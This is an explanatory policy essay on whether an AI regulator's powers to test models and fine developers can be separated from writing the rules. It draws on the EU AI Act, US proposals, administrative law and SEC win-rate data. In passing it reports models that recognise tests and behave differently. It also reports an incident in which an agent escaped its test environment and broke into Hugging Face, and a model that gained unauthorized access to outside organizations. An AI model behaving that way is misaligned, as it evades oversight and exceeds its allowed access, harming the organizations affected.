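# Whether an AI regulator's powers to test models and impose fines can be independent of its role in writing the rules

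## The four functions of a regulator and the meanings of independence

A regulator is a public body that oversees an industry. It may write rules for firms, inspect firms and their products, and punish firms that break the rules. Governments are now acquiring such powers over advanced artificial intelligence, including the power to make developers open their models to testing and the power to fine them. Whether those two powers can be independent of rule-writing depends on what "independent" means. The word has at least five relevant meanings, and an arrangement can be independent in one sense and wholly dependent in another.

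The question has become practical in the past year. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission, the European Union's executive, has been able to demand access to AI models for evaluation, order corrective measures, and fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The first formal requests went to developers on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In the United States, testing is still formally voluntary. A June 2026 presidential order asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess a frontier model before release, as Cameron reported in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (2026), though Conner calls the result a de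 facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

Three proposals in Congress would go further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a testing regime and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). They differ on who does the testing. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies. The MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act would rely on independent verification organizations, private bodies that the government licenses or designates to assess developers or their systems.

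The models are general-purpose, the kind behind chatbots and coding agents. Developers train them on very large amounts of data, and a single model can then do many different tasks competently. "Frontier" models are the most capable of these at any given time. In a model evaluation, testers give the model tasks, and sometimes tools such as a web browser, and record, for example, whether it will write a working cyberattack or help someone make a pathogen.

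A test result depends partly on judgment, because testers choose the tasks, how hard to push the model, and what counts as success. The International AI Safety Report also found that some models can tell a test from real use and change their behavior accordingly (reported in AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*). Competent people can therefore disagree about what a test showed, so it matters who chose the testers and who settles the disagreement.

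### The four functions

Rule-writing means deciding what firms must do, both through binding rules and through the codes and guidelines that shape how officials apply them. If a statute requires "adequate" safeguards and a regulator publishes guidance on what is adequate, the guidance may matter more to a developer's engineers than the statute does.

Compelled evaluation is testing that the developer has a legal duty to permit. *Article 92* of the EU's AI Act gives the European Commission one such power. The Commission may request access to a model through an API (a connection that lets other software send the model queries) or through other technical means, including source code. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, the deadline, and the fines for refusing access, which make the power enforceable.

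Someone must also choose and pay the evaluators, who may be government staff, contractors or a private firm. This should count as a separate function, because whoever chooses the evaluator has some influence over the method, and whoever pays has some over whether the evaluator gets another contract.

Sanctioning has three steps, which different people may carry out. First, an official formally accuses the developer of breaking a rule, which is called a charge. Someone then decides whether a breach occurred. If it did, someone sets the penalty. A court or tribunal may then review the decision.

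Asimow (2023), in *Greenlighting Administrative Prosecution*, regards the decision to charge, rather than the later finding, as probably the most consequential in the process. He interviewed former heads and staff of five American agencies that both prosecute and judge, along with law professors and defense lawyers. The agencies settled between 30 and 95 percent of charged cases before a hearing. A charge usually brings bad publicity, and fighting it brings legal fees, lost executive time and a better-than-even chance of losing. A firm that settles never gets a contested ruling on the evidence, so the charge in effect decides its case. In the six months to March 2022, the judges of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, issued one initial decision.

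A court reviewing a regulator's decision may ask only whether the regulator acted reasonably and within its powers, or it may conduct a full review and decide the facts, the law and the penalty afresh. The Natural Gas Policy Act of 1978 came close to providing full review. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) could assess a civil penalty, but to enforce it the agency had to go to a district court with authority to consider the law and the facts anew. A former acting general counsel of the agency reasoned in a 1984 article, *Separation of Functions at the FERC*, that such penalties would appear to fall outside the usual statutory duty to keep prosecuting staff away from the decision, presumably because a fresh hearing before a judge makes barriers inside the agency less necessary.

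One institution often holds two or more of these functions, an arrangement called a combination of functions. Bendor and Yadin, in *Regulation and the Separation of Powers*, complain that regulatory agencies often legislate, execute and punish with almost no supervision from other branches of government.

### Five meanings of "independent"

The least demanding meaning is *legal independence*, which requires only that a legislature can grant the power to test or to fine without granting authority to write rules. Both powers clearly meet this standard. A fine requires a rule, but the body that imposes the fine need not have written the rule. Criminal courts, for example, fine people under statutes that legislators wrote. The AI Act allows evaluations to assess whether a developer complies with its obligations or to investigate systemic risks. Assessing compliance requires a rule to measure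 the developer against, but a regulator could investigate risks even if no rule on the subject existed.

*Personal independence* means that different people decide. The usual way to achieve it is internal separation, in which different staff within one institution perform the functions, with barriers between them. The worry behind these barriers is that people who have built a case want to win it. Under a typical rule of the American transport department, reproduced in eCFR's *Separation of functions*, staff who took an active part in investigating or prosecuting a case should not decide it, advise the person who does, or privately give that person facts, in the proceedings the rule covers.

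An agency can separate its functions internally only up to a point, because the chains of command for investigating, prosecuting and judging all meet in the head of the agency. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that studies agency procedure, pointed this out in *The Split-Enforcement Model for Agency Adjudication* (1986). The Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how federal agencies work, bars investigators and prosecutors from judging the same case but exempts agency heads, as ACUS's *Completed projects* notes. The chains can also meet lower down. When FERC reorganized its lawyers in 1984, it reduced its internal separation, though it did not end it, by moving the meeting point from the general counsel to the associate general counsels beneath. One supervisor could then oversee both the lawyers who tried a case and the lawyers who drafted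 the commission's opinion in it.

*Institutional independence*, or institutional separation, means that a different institution, under a different head, decides the cases. In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) writes workplace safety standards, inspects workplaces and files complaints against employers. A separate three-member commission, with its own judges, decides whether the employer broke the standard. ACUS calls this arrangement split enforcement. OSHA's inspectors and the commission's judges have no common supervisor, whereas FERC's associate general counsels supervised both sets of lawyers.

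*Financial independence* means that a body gets its money from somewhere other than the rule-writer. A tribunal may get its budget from the legislature or from the agency whose cases it hears. A testing laboratory may have its own director and premises but still depend on contracts from the regulator. An organization chart would show the tribunal or laboratory as a separate institution even if the rule-writer funded it.

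*Interpretive independence*, the easiest kind to overlook, means that a decision does not depend on the rule-writer's reading of the rule. ACUS recommended that Congress generally require separate tribunals to accept the rule-writing agency's interpretation of a standard unless that interpretation is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. Such a tribunal is free to decide what happened but has little freedom to decide what the rule required. The same issue arises in testing. An evaluator can report that a model wrote a working attack program without interpreting any rule, but reporting that the safeguards were "inadequate" requires a standard, which quite possibly comes from the regulator's guidance.

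In political argument, "independent" often means independent of industry. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined other organizations in asking Senate leaders for mandatory, independent audits of AI models, arguing that voluntary transparency reaches only as far as the companies allow. An evaluator can be independent of industry and still depend on the rule-writer. Under Article 68 of the AI Act, for example, the Commission selects a scientific panel whose members must be independent of every AI provider, and the implementing regulation (EUR-Lex) leaves the experts' pay to the Commission's own rules.

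Six American companies have agreed with a White House task force to hire external auditors by December 31, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). Here, "external" means outside the company, although the company still hires the auditor.

A regulator can be independent of elected politicians even if its functions are not independent of one another. Lawyers have long called the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection and competition authority, an independent agency because Congress set out to limit the President's power to dismiss its members. Yet it is one of the five agencies Asimow studied because they combine prosecuting with judging.

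### A disputed test

A hypothetical case shows how these meanings differ. Suppose a statute requires developers to maintain "adequate safeguards" against the use of their models in cyberattacks, and official guidance explains what is adequate. Officials order a developer to open its new model to testing. After a long effort, the evaluators get the model to write a program that breaks into a practice network, and the developer is fined.

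The developer has three objections. It says that the evaluators tested a version of the model without the public version's protective filters, and that the model recognized the exercise as a test and did something it would not have done for a customer. It also argues that "adequate" cannot mean able to withstand an attacker with unlimited patience. The first two objections are about facts, and the third is about what the rule means.

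The table shows how the case would be handled under three arrangements. In the combined regulator, one group of officials does all the work under a single board. With internal separation, the staff work in separate units under the same board. The version of institutional separation shown here copies the workplace safety model and adds a separate testing institute.

| Step | Combined regulator | Internal separation | Institutional separation |
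|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the guidance on "adequate" | Staff and board | Policy unit and board | Standards agency |
| Orders the test | The same staff | Testing unit | Testing institute |
| Chooses and pays the evaluators | The same staff | Testing unit, from the regulator's budget | Testing institute, from its own budget |
| Brings the charge | The same staff, with the board's approval | Enforcement unit, with the board's approval | Standards agency |
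| Finds a breach | Board | Hearing officer, then board | Tribunal |
| Sets the fine | Board | Hearing officer, then board | Tribunal |
| Reviews the decision | Court | Court | Court |

Under the combined regulator, the developer takes its complaint about the missing filters to a board whose staff chose the evaluators and accepted their method. Its complaint about the word "adequate" goes to the same board, which approved the guidance. The board may still decide correctly, but everyone who hears the case before it reaches a court has already taken a position on it.

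Internal separation changes how the facts are heard, because a hearing officer who had no part in the test can question the evaluators, look at how the model behaved, and conclude that the test proved nothing about the public version. But the board can then overrule the hearing officer, and the same board members approved the charge. *Accusers as Adjudicators in Agency Enforcement Proceedings* treats this overlap as a more serious problem than merely having prosecutors and judges in one agency. The developer is hardly better off on the meaning of "adequate," since the hearing officer works for the institution that wrote the guidance and the board makes the final decision on what it means.

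With institutional separation, the tribunal's view of the test stands unless a court overturns it, and the standards agency cannot overrule it. But if the legislature has followed the ACUS recommendation, the tribunal must apply the standards agency's reading of "adequate" as long as that reading is lawful and not arbitrary. Its members might think the guidance is far too strict and still have to find a breach. The decision is therefore made by an institution independent of the rule-writer, but it rests on the rule-writer's interpretation.

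The answers can also be reversed. If a developer under the combined regulator can appeal to a court with full review, judges will decide for themselves what "adequate" means, even though one institution wrote the guidance, ran the test, brought the charge and set the fine. If the testing institute keeps its separate director but a yearly contract from the standards agency replaces its budget, it is institutionally independent but financially dependent. When the next disputed result comes in, its director will know that the agency decides whether to renew the contract.

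All of this assumes that the developer contests the charge. If it settles instead, neither the hearing officer nor the tribunal rules on the missing filters, and the tribunal affects the settlement only through what each side expects it would have decided. Under the arrangement in the table, the standards agency wrote the guidance and brought the charge, so the testing institute is the only separate body that has handled the case.

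## How the European Commission combines all four functions for AI models

In the European Union, the developer in the disputed test would have no separate testing institute to deal with and no tribunal to appeal to before going to court. The European Commission can write the guidance, order the test, choose and pay the evaluators, bring the charge, decide whether there was a breach and set the fine. Article 88 of the AI Act gives the Commission exclusive powers to supervise and enforce the rules for general-purpose models, and requires it to entrust this work to its AI Office.

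Article 3(47) of the AI Act defines the AI Office as a function of the Commission, and any mention of the office in the Act counts as a mention of the Commission. When the Act gives one task to the office and another to the Commission, both therefore stay inside one institution. In *Enforcement of the AI Act* (2026), a briefing for members of the European Parliament, Marcelin explained that the office alone enforces the model rules and is also responsible for the codes of practice and guidelines that shape how those rules work.

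### Rules, guidelines and the Code of Practice

The Commission set the central duties together with the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments. The Commission proposed the AI Act, and the other two adopted it in 2024. Every developer that puts a general-purpose model on the European market must, among other things, draw up technical documentation. Developers of models with "systemic risk," meaning risk to such things as public security or democratic processes, must also evaluate their models and assess and reduce the risks. According to Marcelin, a model falls into this group if it reaches a defined level of capability or if the Commission designates it. The Commission can therefore place a developer under the heavier duties and then enforce them.

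These duties leave much open. A duty to assess risks, for example, does not specify how many tests a developer must run or how hard testers should try to defeat the safeguards. The Commission supplies much of the detail through guidelines, which are not legally binding, and implementing acts, which are binding rules made under a power in the statute. A committee of national representatives votes on drafts of the implementing acts discussed here and can block them.

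The most detailed guidance is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The Commission's AI Office opened the drafting on September 30, 2024, with nearly 1,000 participants from AI companies, industry bodies, civil society and universities, according to Agence Europe's *EU AI Office launches work on its code of practice*. Experts from outside the Commission chaired the work and wrote the drafts. The Commission had influence through the AI Office, which organized the process and, under *Article 56*, assesses with the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, whether a code covers the statutory duties and achieves its objectives. The same article would have let the Commission impose its own common rules if no adequate code had been ready by August 2, 2025, which the drafters presumably kept in mind.

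The Code is voluntary, and the Commission cannot fine a developer merely for departing from it, because fines are for breaches of the Act. But a developer may rely on an approved code to show that it complies with the Act, until European standards bodies publish a formal technical standard. Under Article 53(4), a developer that follows neither a code nor a standard must show that it has another adequate way of complying. The Code therefore changes what a developer has to prove, and the Commission judges whether the proof is adequate.

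Signing a code of practice also affects penalties. When the Commission sets a fine, Article 101 requires it to take into account the commitments a developer made in a code, but does not specify whether they should raise or lower the fine. A signatory might get a lower fine if it tried to keep its commitments, or a higher one if it ignored them. The Commission could also approve a code by implementing act, giving it "general validity" throughout the EU, which would presumably make it harder for a non-signatory to argue that the code is irrelevant to it.

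Signatories of the Code, who include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI but not Meta, get easier treatment in day-to-day supervision too. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) reports that, under the Commission's guidelines, signatories receive more trust, and other developers can expect more frequent and more detailed requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers before the AI Office, inferred from the office's first requests that it expects developers either to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. If that is right, the office measures even non-signatories against the Code, and a voluntary document becomes the usual interpretation of binding duties.

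The Commission also wrote the rules for its own investigations. The AI Act required it to adopt detailed arrangements for evaluations and fining proceedings, and it did so in July 2026 after a public consultation on the draft (Digital Watch, *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*). The committee of national representatives supported the text, but the Commission alone drafted the procedure that developers must now use to defend themselves against the Commission.

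### The power to test a model

A case would normally start with a request for information under Article 91, which lets the Commission ask for the documentation a developer has to keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance. If the information is insufficient, Article 92 lets the AI Office test the model. The office can also test a model with systemic risk to investigate that risk, in particular after the Commission's scientific panel issues a formal warning, known as a qualified alert. It must consult the AI Board first but does not need the board's consent. Before it asks for access, it may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about the company's own tests and safeguards.

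Under its procedural rules of July 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, the European Commission can ask for access to a model's source code, the infrastructure that hosts it, and its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves. A tester who has the weights can alter the model, for example to weaken its tendency to refuse dangerous requests, and see what it can then do. The Commission can also ask to inspect and change the state of the system while testers interact with it. Access may extend to everything the developer's own employees can reach, if that suits the purpose of the evaluation, and the developer must not impose technical limits that would materially impede the work.

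In the earlier example, the developer complained that evaluators had tested its model without the public version's filters. Under these rules, the developer probably could not refuse to provide an unfiltered version, since its own staff have one. It could still argue that the result showed little about the product customers use. The Commission would have ordered the test and would also be the first to judge that argument.

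The Commission may also require the developer to switch off any logging that could record what the testers do, as far as necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. This makes sense because a developer that saw the test questions could train its model to pass them. But with logging off, the developer has no record of its own, so if it later disputes the result, it must rely on the Commission's account of how the testers obtained it.

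An evaluation can have consequences other than a fine. Under Article 93, the Commission may request that a developer reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk at EU level. The Commission or its appointed experts carry out the evaluation, and the Commission decides whether the concern meets that standard. It may also request, without a prior evaluation, that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model if this is necessary and appropriate. Although these are called requests, the Commission can fine a developer that fails to comply.

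During a structured dialogue, the developer can avoid a contested decision by offering commitments to reduce the risk. The Commission may make those commitments binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, in which a company can end an investigation by promising to change its behavior, without a formal finding that it broke the law. The regulator's view of the evidence then prevails without anyone else ruling on it, as in the American settlements that Asimow studied.

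### Choosing, paying and removing the evaluators

The Commission can test models with its own staff or appoint outside experts. It can appoint members of the scientific panel directly, buy the work through public procurement, or publish a call for applicants. It can keep a list of the applicants it accepts and later appoint experts from that list without another selection.

Under the European Commission's July regulation, an outside expert must be independent of AI developers. The Commission looks at whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and at contracts between them over at least the previous 12 months. The expert must also declare any interests. A developer may object to an expert it thinks is not independent.

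The list also requires the Commission to take into account any earlier appointment of the expert to conduct evaluations on its behalf. This item is part of the assessment of independence from developers, although it concerns the expert's ties to the regulator. The regulation is unclear on whether earlier work for the Commission counts for or against the expert. Such work might show that the expert has already passed the Commission's checks, or it might indicate that the expert has come to depend on the Commission as a client. The regulation does not limit repeat appointments or prohibit appointing a laboratory that earns most of its income from the Commission.

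An expert has some protection once appointed, because an unwelcome finding is not a ground for dismissal. The Commission may end an appointment if a change in circumstances casts serious doubt on the expert's independence, if the expert fails to protect confidential information, or if a developer's objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the criteria. However, the Commission is free to give the next contract to someone else.

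The scientific panel is best placed to contradict the AI Office, but the Commission is involved in almost everything the panel does. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) gives the panel up to 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms. The Commission appoints the chair on the panel's recommendation. The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, run the panel's secretariat. The secretariat checks members for conflicts of interest and must agree to the panel's rules of procedure.

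A simple majority of the panel's members can still issue a qualified alert about a model without being asked, and the office cannot stop them. The office has two weeks to process a complete alert, after which it decides whether to start using its powers or close the matter. If the panel needs information from a developer to carry out a task, a third of its members must back the request, and the office then decides whether it is necessary and proportionate.

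Members' pay also favors work that the AI Office wants. They receive fees as rapporteurs or contributors on tasks the office has requested, but the regulation provides no fee for an alert they prepare on their own initiative. An expert who spends weeks gathering evidence that the office has overlooked a danger may therefore not be paid for it.

### From preliminary findings to a fine

The Commission may fine a developer that intentionally or negligently broke the Act, withheld information or supplied misleading information, refused access for an evaluation, or failed to carry out a measure the Commission requested. Article 101 caps the fine for each of these breaches at 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, although Christoph gives a lower cap of 1 percent of turnover for refusing information or access. Christoph estimates that 3 percent would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent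 company.

Before fining a developer, the Commission must send it the preliminary findings, in effect the charge, and let it respond. The Commission's July regulation gives the developer at least 21 days to reply in writing, in no more than 50 pages, excluding annexes that contain only evidence. The Commission may ignore anything that arrives late, but it can extend the deadline if the developer gives good reasons before it expires.

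The developer may see the Commission's file only after it receives the preliminary findings. It then gets every document the findings mention, minus business secrets and other confidential material. For the rest of the file, the Commission normally gives unredacted access only to a limited number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts whom the developer hires, and they may not share the contents with its employees. In a dispute over a test, the engineers who built the model might never learn exactly how an outside evaluator had tested it if the evaluator successfully claimed that its methods were a business secret.

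The right to see the file also does not cover internal documents of the Commission and of the scientific panel. The regulation does not specify whether the working notes of the Commission's own testers are internal documents. Suppose the testers ran the cyberattack test 40 times and the model succeeded only twice. The developer would want the records of the 38 failures, but the Commission would hold the only copy if it had made the developer turn off its own logging.

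In urgent cases, the July regulation allows the Commission to order interim measures before it opens proceedings, if there is a risk of serious damage and the evidence at first sight shows a breach. These measures can include keeping a model off the market. Articles 91, 92, 93 and 101 do not mention interim measures. The regulation may add less than it seems to, because Article 93 already allows the Commission to request that a developer restrict or withdraw a model. Even so, the Commission drafted this power for itself in a regulation that was supposed to settle procedure.

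The regulation does not provide for a hearing officer, an oral hearing or a barrier between the staff who investigate and those who decide. The officials who ran a test may help write the preliminary findings, read the developer's reply and draft the final decision. The regulation has no equivalent of the American rule on separation of functions, which keeps investigators from advising whoever decides the case. The Commission could create such a barrier, since Article 88 leaves its internal organization up to the Commission, but it could also remove the barrier whenever it wanted.

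In competition cases, the Commission also investigates companies, charges them, decides whether they broke the law and fines them. But a company accused of joining a cartel can ask for an oral hearing, and a hearing officer from outside the department that built the case conducts it. The officer also settles disputes over access to the file and reports to the commissioners on whether the company was able to exercise its rights, but does not decide whether there was a cartel. This modest safeguard puts at least one person without a stake in the investigation between the case team and the commissioners. An AI developer that thinks the AI Office is withholding a document must instead complain to the Commission itself.

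The first decision-maker fully separate from the Commission is the Court of Justice of the European Union. Article 101 gives it "unlimited jurisdiction" over decisions fixing a fine, and it may cancel, reduce or increase the amount. This is close to full review of the penalty's size. In competition cases, however, the EU's judges have applied similar wording only to the amount of the fine. They have reviewed the finding of a breach for its legality, which can involve close scrutiny but does not mean deciding the case afresh.

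The court's unlimited jurisdiction covers only fines. A developer can ask the court to annul a recall or an interim ban, but the judges could only review whether the decision was lawful, not replace it with a milder one. For a company that earns most of its money from one model, a recall could easily cost more than a fine of 3 percent of its turnover, so the court has less power to review the measure that such a company may fear more.

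### Enforcement since August 2026

The developers' duties began on August 2, 2025, a year before the European Commission could enforce them. During that year, the AI Office received information from developers and held what the Commission calls technical compliance dialogues with them, to improve how developers assess and reduce risks. The same office now decides whether those practices are good enough.

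The first formal requests for information went to more than 30 developers in late August, according to Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*. They covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, as Euractiv reported in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions. The AI Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, according to Mätzler, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. The adviser appears to be Professor Abate, whose field the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* gives as the safety, verification and control of AI-enabled systems.

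The first real dispute arose from incidents in the summer. An OpenAI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. An Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier warned that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models, as Cornelißen reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). By mid-October the Commission was investigating both companies, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these documents insufficient and sent formal requests, Constantin wrote in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), citing the Euronews report.

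Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers these incidents. It exempts certain research and testing that takes place before a model goes on the market, and both break-ins happened during tests. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, also found legal experts who question how far the Commission's powers extend. The Commission has to decide this before any court does, because it cannot investigate until it concludes that it has the authority. Its interpretation will probably govern the early cases unless a developer refuses a request and risks a fine.

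Press accounts through October describe requests for information and investigations, but no compelled evaluations, formally opened fining proceedings or fines. Nobody has yet seen how the Commission chooses an evaluator for a contested case or handles a developer's objections to a test, so any judgment about the regime's fairness in practice must rest on the legal texts.

Staffing limits what the Commission can do with these powers. Its *European AI Office* page lists more than 125 people in six units, but much of their work, such as promoting AI in health care and robotics, is unrelated to supervising frontier models. Only 40 work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Just before enforcement began, the unit that would use the new powers had 36 people, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person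 team* (2026). A report by the group Pour Demain, cited by Christoph, recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Christoph adds that there are even fewer outside evaluators qualified to assess frontier models. A small unit with few specialists to choose from will find it hard to keep testers separate from case handlers or to avoid repeatedly hiring the same laboratory.

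The combination of functions is spreading beyond models. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments proposed by the Commission in November 2025 that became law in July 2026, also gave the Commission exclusive control over AI systems built by the company that made the underlying model, and over AI systems that belong to a very large online platform or search engine. The Commission has again drafted the procedure that it would apply itself. Its draft rules for these cases, published on October 12, cover access to the file and time limits for fines (Rijo, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, 2026).

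### Why one European enforcer

The Commission describes the AI Office as the foundation of a single system of AI governance in Europe. The Act's preamble justifies giving enforcement to the Commission as the best use of expertise gathered at EU level. Christoph argues that central enforcement avoids the fragmentation seen in data protection law, which is enforced by 27 national authorities, some of them short of resources and inconsistent. National enforcement of the AI Act's other rules also started slowly. Marcelin noted that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, the Commission's list showed a designated contact point for only eight of the 27 member states.

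This is a good case for having one enforcer instead of 27. It does not explain why the enforcer should also write the guidance and choose the evaluators, since a separate EU agency could enforce the rules just as centrally. The point about expertise comes closer to justifying the combination. If only a few dozen officials in Brussels understand frontier models well enough to test them, splitting those officials between two institutions might leave both short of staff. But that argument would weaken if the office grew to the size Pour Demain recommends.

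### How independent the regime is

Under the AI Act, the Commission's powers to test models and impose fines are legally independent of its role in writing the rules. The Act grants these powers in their own articles, and neither depends on the Commission's authority to issue guidelines or adopt implementing acts. Parliament and the Council could move both powers to another body and leave the rule-writing with the Commission.

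The AI Office has one unit for regulation and compliance and another for AI safety, so different people may in practice write guidance and run tests. But both units answer to the same head, and the published rules do not guarantee personal independence, because they do not stop an official from doing both jobs. The rules address role conflicts in any detail only for outside experts. When the Commission appoints a member of the scientific panel to evaluate a model, it must consider whether the appointment could compromise the member's current work for the panel, and if so must give that work to someone else.

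The Court of Justice is the first institution independent of the Commission that can decide whether a particular developer broke the rules. The AI Board can advise, the scientific panel can issue alerts, and the national committee can block an implementing act, but none of them can make that decision. The evaluators are not financially independent of the Commission, because it pays its own testers, the outside experts and the panel members, and also decides whom to hire next.

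As for interpretive independence, the Commission applies its own reading of the Act at every stage until a case reaches court. The judges can reject that reading, and no rule requires them to defer to the guidelines or the Code. But a developer benefits from this only if it takes its case to court. If it instead offers binding commitments during a structured dialogue, it accepts the Commission's view of what "adequate" means, and the judges never hear the case.

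## The arguments for separating the functions and for combining them

The European Commission's combination of functions is a defect only if writing the rules and investigating a company make an institution worse at judging the case. The argument for separating them is that an institution that wrote a rule wants to see it vindicated, and one that investigated a company has committed itself to a theory of what the company did. On this view, both attitudes affect the institution's findings, so a separate decision-maker would make fewer mistakes.

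Rotunda (1971), in *The Combination of Functions in Administrative Actions*, worried that an official who acts as both prosecutor and judge can end up "captured by his own thinking." This concern applies even when no one is corrupt. Rotunda set aside the official who favors an industry in the hope of a job there. He was also not troubled by officials with firm views on the law, since he thought good administrators should believe in the laws they enforce.

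### How officials come to believe their own case

Rotunda's tolerance of firm views weakens the claim about rule-writers. Someone who wants a rule to succeed has no obvious reason to punish a company that obeyed it. It is also hard to predict whether pride would make a rule-writer harsher or more lenient. Suppose a regulator approves a code of practice for AI developers, a company signs it, and the company's model then helps someone attack a hospital. The regulator might be tempted to find that the company broke the code, because the alternative is admitting that the code was too weak. But if it had praised the company's compliance a month earlier, it might be tempted to find no breach.

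The claim about investigators has more support. In *The Combination of the Investigative and Prosecutorial Function and the Adjudicative Function* (2004), Wouter Wils, a European Commission official, analyzed the Commission's enforcement of competition law and identified several ways in which investigating a company can bias the later decision. One is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. AI testers who suspect that a model can write attack software might stop testing as soon as it succeeds, but keep trying new methods if it fails.

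Wils also pointed to hindsight and the wish to justify past effort. People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, so an official who knows that a model caused harm may think the developer should have foreseen it. An official who drops a case after two years also has to admit that the time was wasted. Finally, officials want to show results, and legislators and journalists notice a large fine but rarely a sensible decision to close a case.

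Wils's account of the biases is more persuasive because he thinks the Commission's system can work despite them. He served for more than a decade as one of the Commission's hearing officers in competition cases, and MLex reported that he would return to the post. In a later paper, *The Compatibility with Fundamental Rights of the EU Antitrust Enforcement System*, he argued that European human rights law provides no grounds for abandoning the combination.

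Former commissioners describe similar pressures. Philip Elman, who served on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), wrote in 1971 that an agency may fear that dismissing its own complaint will look like admitting a costly mistake. Kuehn, in *Bias in environmental agency decision making*, adds that an investigator who becomes the judge may rely on facts that never came up at the hearing, which the accused company had no chance to answer. An AI evaluator who had spent months testing a model would know many such facts.

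An American aviation case described by Rotunda shows how an institution can publicly commit itself to a conclusion. After an airliner crashed, the Civil Aeronautics Board investigated and published a report that blamed the pilot. Two days later, a hearing examiner in a separate proceeding also found the pilot at fault. The pilot appealed his suspension to the board, which upheld it, and a federal court let the decision stand. The board's members may well have been right about the crash, but they could not have ruled for the pilot without contradicting their own report. An AI regulator would be in the same position if it published an alarming evaluation of a model and then had to decide whether the developer had broken the law.

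Officials also have reason to be careful, because a defeat in court is usually more embarrassing than a dropped case. After EU judges overturned three of the Commission's merger bans in 2002, the Commission began asking officials from outside a case team to challenge the team's reasoning. Defenders of combining the functions add that a board that votes to charge a company has decided only that there is reason to believe the company broke the law, and can change its mind after hearing the defense. The US Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 1948, when cement companies complained that the FTC had condemned their pricing system in a report before charging them. The Court held that the commissioners' earlier views did not prove that their minds were "irrevocably closed."

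A separate decision-maker can also make mistakes, because it may know less about the subject and be easily misled by whichever side has the better lawyers. Whether separation would reduce mistakes is therefore an empirical question, and two American agencies have produced most of the evidence on it.

### Win rates at the Securities and Exchange Commission

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) allows a nearly direct comparison between agency judges and federal courts, because for several years it could bring many of its cases before either. Before 2010, it could seek fines in its own hearings only from firms and people registered with it, such as stockbrokers, and had to sue everyone else in federal court. The Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the financial crisis, let it seek fines from almost anyone before its administrative law judges, who are agency employees with career appointments.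 *A Tale of Two Enforcement Venues* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2020) explains that critics called this a home-court advantage because the SEC prosecutes the case, appoints the judge and faces no jury.

In May 2015, the Wall Street Journal published figures that seemed to support the critics. It reported that the SEC had won against 90 percent of defendants before its own judges between October 2010 and March 2015, but against only 69 percent in federal court, according to JD Supra's *The SEC Justifies its Home Court Advantage*. Defendants quoted the figures in lawsuits, and members of Congress relied on the newspaper's reporting when they introduced two bills to change the system.

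Velikonja (2017), in *Are the SEC's Administrative Law Judges Biased?*, checked these figures against every enforcement action the SEC filed in fiscal years 2007 to 2015. After she removed proceedings that followed from an earlier judgment or duplicated another case, 8,021 defendants remained. She could reproduce the newspaper's percentages only by leaving out summary judgments, in which a judge decides without a trial because the important facts are not in real dispute. The SEC's own judges issued only seven summary judgments, while courts issued 357, of which the SEC won 344. Leaving them out therefore removed most of the SEC's victories in court.

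The table gives the newspaper's figures and then Velikonja's, which depend on which outcomes she counts.

| Outcomes counted | SEC wins in federal court | SEC wins before its own judges |
|---|---|---|
| Wall Street Journal's figures | 69% | 90% |
| Trials and full hearings only | 82.7% (105 of 127) | 89.1% (139 of 156) |
| All contested decisions, including summary judgments | 87.5% (449 of 513) | 89.6% (146 of 163) |
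| The same, plus cases the SEC appears to have dropped as unwinnable | 80.2% (449 of 560) | 89.0% (146 of 164) |

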